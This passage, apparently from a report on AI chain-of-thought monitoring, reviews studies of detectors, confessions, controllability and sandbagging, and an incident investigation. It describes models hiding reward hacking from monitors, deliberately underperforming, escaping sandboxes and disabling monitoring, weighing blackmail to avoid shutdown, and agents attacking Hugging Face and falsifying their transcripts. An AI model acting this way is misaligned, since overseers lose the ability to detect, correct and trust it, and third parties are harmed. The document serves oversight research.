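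It still caught about 99% when the clue was trivial, and this result matters most for traces written after the decision. The model could read off such an answer before writing anything, and it often didn't acknowledge the clue in its trace. METR didn't edit these traces to see whether the answers changed, so we can only infer that the text played no part, but that inference is fairly safe when the clue states the answer outright.

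### What gave the models away

The detector was instructed to look for calculations unrelated to the problem and answers with no reasoning leading to them. Both signs remain when a model does not mention the clue. To remove them, the model would have had to write plausible working for a problem it could not solve.

METR hired expert prompters from the company Gray Swan, who spent 119 hours trying to make the models less faithful or to fool the detector. They had models shout "Eureka!" and state the answer, talk like cavemen who feel numbers in the stars, or solve an "Enigma" while hiding their steps from the Nazis. When told to wrap everything in three layers of encoding, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced text in a standard format that anyone can decode, which decoded to a statement that the hint gave the answer as 204. These prompts lowered relaxed faithfulness on easy clues but not on hard ones.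 They didn't fool the detector, because the traces were so odd that the model was plainly not just solving the problem.

The detector may therefore be responding partly to odd text. METR tested its false alarms on ten prompts without clues, and only one, an honest version of the caveman prompt, noticeably changed how the models wrote. That prompt produced 12 of the 32 false alarms. By METR's counts, the detector wrongly flagged about 18% of the correct solutions written in caveman style and under 3% of the rest. A model with its own strange writing habits, like the agents in the Hugging Face incident that gave common words private meanings, could set off many false alarms. If the developer then told the detector to ignore strange writing, it would probably miss more real cases.

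The comparison was also easier than it would be in practice, because the model got a clue only when it couldn't solve the problem without one. The detector may therefore have learned to distinguish failed mathematics from successful mathematics. METR largely acknowledges this when it warns that the two groups came from different kinds of prompt. A harder test would give the model clues to problems it can solve, then check whether the detector can tell if the model used the clue or solved the problem itself.

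The result has several other limits. Using a clue is a stand-in for harmful behaviour, and METR calls it a rather strained one. The 21,272 runs are far from independent, since on average only about 55 clues required written reasoning and many of those came from the same templates. The prompt also told the models to use the clue, so they had little reason to conceal it. Although some of the red team's prompts asked for concealment, no model had learned through training that concealment was rewarded. METR considers the detector good enough for low-stakes monitoring, such as looking for deliberately insecure code, but not for ensuring that a model never hacks into an important system.

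### What newer models have changed

All three models in the study date from 2025. Later models can generally do more without writing out their reasoning, so METR's findings about clues that required a trace now apply to fewer tasks. The detection result for trivial clues depends on models being bad at disguising their traces, not on whether they need a trace, and some models are no longer bad at disguising them.

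The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes controllability tests from March 2026, in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome". Most of the models complied less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 broke a ban on the word "XOR", noted its mistake and then used the word four more times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Gray Swan's prompters had concentrated on, scored highest at 36.1%. This makes METR's result a little more impressive, since the model best able to control its trace still couldn't evade the detector.

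Some later models have much more control over their traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, has readable reasoning by default but can often defeat trace monitoring when it has a motive to, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. OpenAI has also reported growing control in its Astra models. For models like these, a good detection rate on ordinary runs is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, because the traces may be readable only while the model has no reason to change them.

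Some of a model's internal states may never appear in its trace. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into plain English. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the model refused and gave ethical reasons without mentioning a test, while the translated activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". Across 16 evaluations, the tool found signs that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of them. In most, this recognition almost never appeared in the trace. The translations could be wrong, because the tool is trained to produce text from which a second network can reconstruct the activations, not to produce true text. But the finding fits METR's warning that a trace may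 not show simple behaviours, such as acting a little differently in tests.

Other models also often write that they might be in an evaluation. In a November 2026 OpenAI study of six models, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A detection rate therefore holds only for the model and behaviour measured.

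### Confessions

The extreme case of a post-hoc trace is a report that the model writes after it has finished answering, so the report can't have influenced the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write such reports, called confessions.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the stated and implied instructions and goals that its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes anything uncertain or ambiguous. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets a good score for the confession.

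In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to convince a grader. The opening sentence, marked 12, had 11 words. The model reported in its confession that it had not met the word counts.

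OpenAI tested confessions on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including scheming, breaking instructions and making things up. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all runs, so the share of bad runs that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in half of all runs, it failed to confess in about 9% of the bad ones, and if it misbehaved in a fifth, about 22%. The 4.4% therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.7% of clue uses that METR's detector missed.

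Almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is encouraging about the model's honesty, but it also means a confession can cover only problems the model noticed, such as a shortcut it knew it was taking. Checking whether the code works still requires running it, because it may contain bugs the model missed.

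OpenAI also tried to break the method by using a weak model to compute both rewards. The model learned to exploit the weak grader in its main answers, which scored higher with that grader while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. The confessions instead became more accurate, until the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account with evidence is easier to write than a coherent false one that satisfies the grader. This seems plausible for a miscounted sentence. It is less certain for a capable model with a strong reason to hide something, since the false account would then be worth the effort.

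Confessions do fairly well on the four conditions. They vary with the behaviour, they contain claims that people can often check, such as a word count, and their training removes the usual reward for hiding. They also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought, so they could still work if a new architecture removed readable reasoning. OpenAI presents them as a small proof of concept. They only reveal bad behaviour, and a confession requested after the answer comes too late to stop a harmful action.

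*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) addresses the timing by giving agents a tool to report covert misbehaviour when they engage in it. For GPT-4.1, this cut the share of successful attacks that went undetected from 56% to 6%. It also outperformed outside monitors of similar capability across 15 environments unlike those in training. Agents trained to report misbehaviour they had been instructed to carry out also reported uninstructed misbehaviour. This matters because developers can only train on the instructed kind.

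### When training penalizes the text

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run. This figure is the drop in the frequency of hacking-related terms, according to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report. But solution features associated with reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task) became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

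These percentages have different bases, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Hacking terms fell much more, which suggests that many traces still disclosed the shortcut, but briefly or in milder words, although the two measures may not match well. A developer who tracked only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working. The largest share of shortcuts that a monitor could detect from mentions in the trace fell from about 89% to 64%.

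Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Both runs need some caution because the affected run was small and not part of any production model, and the 26% comes from indirect signs in the solutions.

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion in March 2025, when it deliberately penalized a model for "bad thoughts". The penalty could improve performance in the short run, but it left most of the misbehaviour in place and the model learned to hide its intent. Another company has also seen this effect, by mistake.

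The mistake may be the more worrying of the two, because the condition about rewards is the hardest for an outsider to check and even the developer can be wrong about it. Thezvi reports that Google's stated policy is not to train against its monitors or use their output as a training signal, but thinks indirect pressure may still be making monitoring harder. Developers train final answers to look acceptable, and that tendency could spread to the reasoning. A customer who relies on traces should at least ask which graders had access to the reasoning during training, and whether anyone has compared monitor alarms with signs of cheating in the finished work. If alarms become less frequent but signs of cheating don't, the traces are becoming less reliable as evidence.

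The absence of a penalty isn't enough either. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues rewarded models for following cues to wrong answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, 88% of responses exploited a cue without saying so. When the researchers taught the model to acknowledge such cues before the same training, the figure was 6%.

That early training made the cheating visible without making it rarer. The trained model admitted the influence of a cue up to 94% of the time, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Together with the rates of silent cheating, these figures imply that nearly every response from both models exploited the cue. This is still a large gain for a monitor. Anyone who copies the method should also measure how often the model admits to cues it didn't use, because a model that always admitted to using a cue would have no undetected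 cheating, but its admissions would be useless.

### Two cases judged

Suppose the billing company wants to know when its coding agent deletes a test that the code still fails. When engineers edit the agent's written plans and let it continue, it deletes the test anyway, so the trace is post-hoc. The trace still varies with the behaviour, since the monitor in the hypothetical audit described earlier flagged 90 of 100 bad deletions and 5 of 100 harmless ones. An engineer can check any alarm in a few minutes by restoring the test. The developer's graders score the finished program without seeing the reasoning.

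This trace is good enough for deciding which deletions an engineer should review first, but not for allowing the rest without review. The company should repeat the audit whenever the developer releases a new version of the model.

Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications, and reads the traces to find out whether the model marks women down. METR lists taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé as a behaviour that a trace may not show. A model can infer an applicant's sex from a first name without writing anything about it, and the trace could cite "limited supervisory experience" whether or not sex affected the decision. In the diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues, the patient's sex influenced many answers, but the traces almost never mentioned it. If the traces show no bias, the company would also have no log that could confirm its claim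 that the model didn't mark women down. And if the vendor shows the traces to its clients, it has a commercial reason to train the model to write traces that look fair.

A trace that mentioned an applicant's sex would be worth following up. But to find out whether sex affects the scores, the company should change the names on a few hundred applications, run them again and compare the results.

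## Treating a clean trace as evidence of safety

Developers may also argue that a model is safe to release, or to keep running, because a monitor finds no bad intent in its reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable.

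Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records, had Astra write a new last turn for each one, and used a monitor to grade the results for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor never gave the top grade, which is for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. A single action rarely shows whether there is a plan behind it, so this result depends heavily on whether Astra's reasoning would have revealed one.

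Suppose a monitor catches a share *d* of bad cases and raises no alarm in *N* independent runs. With 95% confidence, the true rate of misbehaviour is then below about

3 ÷ (*N* × *d*).

The limit is about 1 in 18,000 turns if OpenAI's monitor would catch every such plan, 1 in 9,000 if it would catch half of them, and 1 in 360 if it would catch 2%. The monitor raises no alarms in all three cases, so the result means little without an estimate of *d*.

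A clean trace is evidence of safety only if nearly all misbehaviour would show in the text, including misbehaviour that a model tries to hide. This is a stronger requirement than readable intent.

### The argument and its premises

The full argument has four premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The model could not carry out the harmful behaviour without writing out reasoning | Tests of the hardest tasks the model can do with no written reasoning |
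| 2. The reasoning it has to write would reveal the behaviour | Tests of how well the model can leave things out or disguise them, and a review of whether training rewarded hiding |
| 3. The monitor would notice | The monitor's detection rate on known cases, including cases where the model tries to hide |
| 4. The monitor read the complete raw traces of runs that resemble real use | Records of which traces reached the monitor, and checks that the model acts the same way outside tests |

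Necessity supports the first premise and low controllability supports the second. Small gaps in several premises add up. If 90% of cases of misbehaviour involve written reasoning, 90% of that reasoning is revealing, and the monitor flags 90% of what is revealing, it catches about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The absence of an alarm then lowers the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of less than 4.

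People can easily mistake the first premise for the second. A task may require written reasoning even though the part that matters for monitoring does not. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis experiment, that part was the influence of the patient's sex. Similarly, a coding agent might have to write out how a billing program rounds its figures before it can change the program. An honest agent would write the same thing. Deciding to leave in an error it had noticed would take the coding agent no extra reasoning.

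A developer who can't show that a model must reason aloud may rely instead on its habit of doing so. That habit is a poor reason to treat a clean trace as evidence of safety, because a model trying to hide something would probably drop it first.

Evidence about training is hard for outsiders to get. OpenAI once accidentally graded some models' traces during reinforcement learning, which might have taught the models to hide things. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewer could make this assessment only because OpenAI had disclosed the accident and published its analysis.

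The fourth premise can fail for mundane reasons. According to OpenAI's system card, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs during UK AISI's tests of Astra. A careless count would treat missing summaries as clean because they contain nothing suspicious. A monitor should record runs with missing summaries as unread. Runs in which the model identifies its task as a possible test are also doubtful evidence about real use, whether or not this changes its behavior.

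### What models can do without writing

UK AISI tests how well a model solves mathematics competition problems when it must answer immediately, without written reasoning. Researchers estimate how long each problem would take a strong student, and the model's **time horizon** is the student time at which it solves half the problems.

UK AISI estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.6 minutes, according to OpenAI's system card. In December 2026, UK AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best model it had tested earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Astra's horizon is roughly nine times the earlier model's in the first comparison and seven times in the second. UK AISI cautioned that the system card's estimate for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems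 during training.

Sol would usually have needed to write something down to solve a problem that takes a student ten minutes, but Astra usually would not. This difference shows how quickly a margin can shrink. The horizon doesn't give a safe limit for other kinds of task, because nobody knows how to convert minutes of competition mathematics into minutes of planning an attack.

The horizon also applies to a single step. An agent that uses software gets the result of each command as new input, so it can do a long job as a series of short steps, each too easy to need written reasoning. An agent that writes no reasoning may therefore be able to carry out an attack that would take a person hours, although its commands will still appear in the log.

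One of OpenAI's tests shows that a model can carry out an attack without revealing it in its trace. The researchers planted a decoy server, told Astra to attack it, and gave a monitor only the traces. When they didn't mention monitoring, the monitor caught every successful attack. They then told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that also saw the commands caught all of them.

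The model in that test was following an order to attack, but misbehaviour can also go unmentioned in the trace when nobody has asked for it. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a UK AISI study, published in July 2026, that put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity runs each. All five cheated, often without reasoning about it in the trace, and some wrote hardly anything before the step that the monitor flagged. When asked afterwards, they named their wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who cleared these models because their traces didn't discuss cheating would have been mistaken about all five.

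### Control over the trace

CoT-Control, the set of controllability tests mentioned earlier, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each is an ordinary benchmark question with an added instruction about the reasoning, and the score is the share of traces that follow it.

The first results were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on 13 models. The frontier models at the time had controllability scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at that time, though it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

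The trends also looked encouraging. Larger models had more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with longer reasoning and further training. One open model's control score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' own summary, adds that control was lower on harder problems. It was reasonable to hope that the training that made models useful for difficult work would also keep their traces hard to manipulate.

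Astra's results, published six months later, went the other way. Because long traces are harder to control, OpenAI compared traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of OpenAI's earlier models. UK AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two tests gave different levels, but both showed a large increase. UK AISI also found that Astra's control fell significantly over longer stretches of reasoning, so longer reasoning still offers some protection.

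A controllability score is only an indirect measure of the risk, because following an odd instruction about wording is different from concealing a plan. The score can also underestimate a model's ability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* describes simple interventions that made models follow such instructions much more often without retraining. One raised average compliance by 34 to 41 percentage points. Some models that scored badly therefore had the ability but didn't start using it on their own.

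These gains were mostly in adding material or changing its style. Results were more mixed for omitting material, the ability that matters most for a clean trace. In the same study, models that were better at adding and restyling tended to be easier to monitor, while models that were better at omitting were often harder to monitor. A developer who cites controllability in a safety case should therefore report the omission score separately, since an average could hide a rise in this dangerous ability if the harmless ones fell.

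*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence that a model's control over its reasoning reduces what its trace reveals. Researchers trained a small open model to control its reasoning in general, but not to evade monitors. The control carried over to kinds of instruction not covered in training. The model could then leave out evidence that a monitor would have used, even without an instruction to hide it. A developer could cause this by accident while trying to make a model follow instructions better.

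### What monitors missed in Astra

OpenAI first tested Astra without encouraging it to avoid detection. Monitors that read only the traces did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length from the two models, most of the difference disappeared.

It did not close in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where a patient's stated opinion could sway the answer. In both, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that appeared unrelated to it. This is worse for a reviewer than a short or empty trace, which at least looks uninformative, because the stated reason looks like a complete account.

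The most serious result comes from a sandbagging test in which OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then checked the traces for signs of sandbagging. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. It caught none of Astra's on a set of programming tasks.

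If at least 89% of deliberate mistakes leave no sign that the monitor can detect, a clean trace lowers the odds of sandbagging by at most a factor of about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.89), which makes it practically useless as evidence of safety. Evaluators use questions like these to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a fall of 16 percentage points could change the decision.

Giving the monitor the rest of the transcript did not solve this. On the multiple-choice questions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes, whether or not the model was told to hide them. A wrong answer given on purpose looks the same as an honest mistake. On the programming tasks, this layer caught under half of Astra's sandbagging, and only 2.1% when Astra was told to evade detection. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably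 catch covert sandbagging by the model.

Tests of monitorability could mislead in the same way. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on coding tasks, its cheating became harder to see, but asking it to be more monitorable made the cheating no easier to see. A model with bad aims would therefore only have to write as usual during the test and reveal less afterwards to make the developer overestimate the detection rate.

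One result supports the clean-trace argument. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while it worked on a programming task, choosing problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected the attempt. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

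That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. The monitor knew what to look for, and number theory is easy to spot in a programming task. Reasoning about how to weaken a payment system looks much like reasoning about how to repair it, so a model might write down most of what it needs without writing anything suspicious. The set of tasks that need no written reasoning also grew a good deal between Sol and Astra, so the limit is not fixed.

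OpenAI's main reply is that most of these results come from instructing the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. This is a fair argument for releasing the model, since OpenAI relies mainly on good behaviour and not on clean traces alone. But monitoring is there in case the model is less well behaved than it seems. If we trust the trace only because we assume good behaviour, it isn't independent evidence of good behaviour.

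Some of the alignment evidence also comes from monitors. In the replay of staff coding tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. The two models would have misbehaved equally often if the monitor's catch rate for Astra was 47% of its rate for Sol. A lower catch rate probably does not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's examples of serious flags are visible actions, such as using a credential without permission, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Missed misbehaviour is a greater concern for the absence of any top-grade flag, because that grade depends on judging intent.

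### Why traces are becoming less dependable

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes. They used controllability and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning as stand-ins for monitorability, and they acknowledge that both are imperfect.

The first of these improves with better pretraining, which Wang and colleagues measured by perplexity (the better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity). Some architectural changes also help models do more without writing out their reasoning. Controllability can rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

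The finding about reinforcement learning conflicts with the March results, in which such training reduced controllability. That evidence included a single small model trained on mathematics, so the trend may not have been general. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning and that architecture did not cause the change in controllability. It was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

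Better pretraining is also the main way to build a more capable model, so developers can't easily avoid this source of the problem. They have more choice about architecture. After reports that Astra passes tokens through the same layers more than once, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Fortune reports that he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A standard would help companies that want to keep traces readable but fear losing to competitors that don't.

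In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI described how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. Taylor personally thought that oversight was then fairly decent, in that people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, but that it might be in an easy phase. The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

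UK AISI's December results on controllability show that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, the report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models can produce misleadingly clean traces than that they do so in practice.

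### What actions, probes and difficulty can add

A developer doesn't have to base the whole argument on the trace. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence towards its monitorability. A gap in the trace matters less if this other evidence would reveal the misbehaviour.

When the harm is obvious, a monitor that also sees the model's actions can catch most of what the trace doesn't reveal. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to sabotage a copy of the company's systems, for example by disabling monitoring, while doing an ordinary coding task. It often evaded a monitor that read only its traces, but a sensitive monitor that read the full transcript caught nearly every case. In another test, Astra had to break out of a sandbox and switch off a monitoring process, and it never evaded the full-transcript monitor.

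OpenAI's real monitoring system did less well on the sabotage tasks. It ranks its alerts, and only top-ranked alerts page the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering one. A safety case should therefore report the detection rate of the system that will run, counting only alerts ranked high enough to make someone respond.

UK AISI's December report is less reassuring about actions. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards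 switched off, so the figure is a poor guide to what customers would see.

The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated actions. This agrees with OpenAI's results and points to a weakness that action monitoring shares with trace monitoring. A short, simple act needs little reasoning and few actions, so it leaves little evidence for either monitor. Adding an action monitor to a trace monitor helps less in these cases than the two detection rates would suggest.

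Action monitoring also depends on having a capable monitor. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a side task without being noticed. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of its attempts that the monitor caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitor already caught it very often from its actions. Without traces, an agent's chance of success seemed to depend on how capable it was relative to the monitor. A company whose newest agent is its most capable model may have no stronger model to monitor it.

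Probes of a model's activations could in principle detect an aim that the model never writes down. They are most attractive for detecting sandbagging, where both the trace and the actions can look innocent. But researchers have to train a probe on known cases, and they need to estimate how many cases it misses before treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. OpenAI says activation monitoring is among the alternatives it is investigating, though UK AISI's May report described the more advanced methods as immature.

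Developers can influence difficulty more directly than any other part of the argument. They can repair a weak sandbox so that an escape takes many steps instead of two, or require a second approval before an agent changes a production system, but they can't make a model worse at doing mathematics without writing out its reasoning. Each obstacle forces a misbehaving model to plan more and do more, which gives both kinds of monitor more evidence.

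UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The lack of a full replacement matters a great deal for detecting sandbagging and subtle sabotage, but little for behaviour that is obvious from an action log.

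OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain point without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for that point, so outsiders can't yet tell how close Astra is to it.

### What a developer can still conclude

How strongly a clean trace counts as evidence of safety depends on the behaviour in question. Suppose the billing company wants to ship its coding agent's work without review whenever the trace is clean. The company should check for deleted tests in the version history instead, because the trace adds almost nothing to that evidence.

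The trace is also weak evidence about whether the agent noticed a bug and chose to leave it in, and in this case there is no log to check instead. So the company needs tests and reviews that would find the bug whatever the agent intended.

A clean trace is stronger evidence against an elaborate plan, such as a flaw spread over several files that has to get past expert review. Designing one would probably take much more reasoning than current models can do without writing it out, and nobody has shown that they can disguise reasoning of that length. If a monitor with a good detection rate read the full trace and all the actions and found nothing, the company can reasonably treat such a plan as unlikely, but it should not conclude the same about simpler kinds of sabotage.

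A developer can turn this into a claim that others can check, such as "In 20,000 runs on tasks like our customers', our monitor read every raw trace and action and found no planted flaws. When we told the model to plant flaws and hide them, the same monitor caught 80%." By the formula above, planted flaws then probably occur in fewer than about 1 in 5,300 runs, provided the model hides them no better in real use than in the test.

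The claim holds for one version of the model, so the developer would have to repeat the test before making it about the next.

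## Investigating an incident after it has happened

Investigators usually ask what happened, what the agent knew, why it acted and what would have prevented the incident. The agent's trace can help answer all four questions, but it is rarely enough to answer any of them by itself. The version history recorded when the coding agent deleted the refund test, and the agent's trace may show that it knew its code still failed that test. Someone has to change the task and run the agent again to find out whether it deleted the test because the task rewarded a test run with no failures.

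| Question | What the trace must offer | What else investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | Text that a reader can follow | Logs that the agent could not alter |
| What did the agent know? | Readable intent | The prompt and everything else the agent had read |
| Why did it act? | Causal faithfulness | Reruns with the suspected reason changed |
| What would have prevented it? | Leads only | Reruns with the proposed fix in place |

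### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

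Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed scope ran from June 26 to July 13 and excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

### Reconstructing the events

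OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the supplied transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

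It then applied a simpler rule and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts in which the agent had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. This check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so a gap in one shows up in the other. Investigators can't find such gaps by looking only at transcripts chosen for seeming suspicious.

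Timing was harder to establish because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated other times from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They put the first execution of commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 UTC on July 11. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent whose reasoning puts it at 17:24:54. The two times may refer to different agents or different clocks, and checking Hugging Face's server logs would be the natural way to find out.

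Those logs are valuable because they come from the victim. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two sides' records match on how the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on July 13, and several agents wrote in their reasoning that their credentials had stopped working.

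An honest trace can still be wrong about events. The agent that started the main message board later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own first message had inspired them. The trace is good evidence of what the agent believed, but the board's records are better evidence of what happened.

### When agents tamper with the record

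The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so some also tried to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of successful falsification in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST".

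Every case they found was a small, obvious test. They could not rule out subtler ones, since a successful forgery would be hard to spot.

Investigators normally check an agent's reasoning against the log of its actions. In this incident, the reasoning helped expose false entries in the log, because agents commented on their tests as they ran them. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning found none. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one of their guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, so the agents had learned to reason without regard to whether a scorer would read it. If that is right, the reasoning was useful partly because nothing had rewarded the agents for hiding things, and investigators can't count on equally useful reasoning from a model trained differently.

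A small sample can miss tampering. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsified entry, a random sample of 30 will contain none of them about 11% of the time, and a sample of 10 will contain none about 48% of the time. The investigators' first search for deception covered only 10 to 30 transcripts and missed the falsified commands. They learned of these on their third visit, when they had the larger set.

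Some records were lost without anyone trying to hide them. When an agent's working environment reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost along with its memory. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board.

The copy of the board also calls for some caution, because by July 19, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator access to the systems that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in a way that matters. To rule this out, investigators would need a copy from a machine that the agents could not reach.

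### Relying on AI analysts

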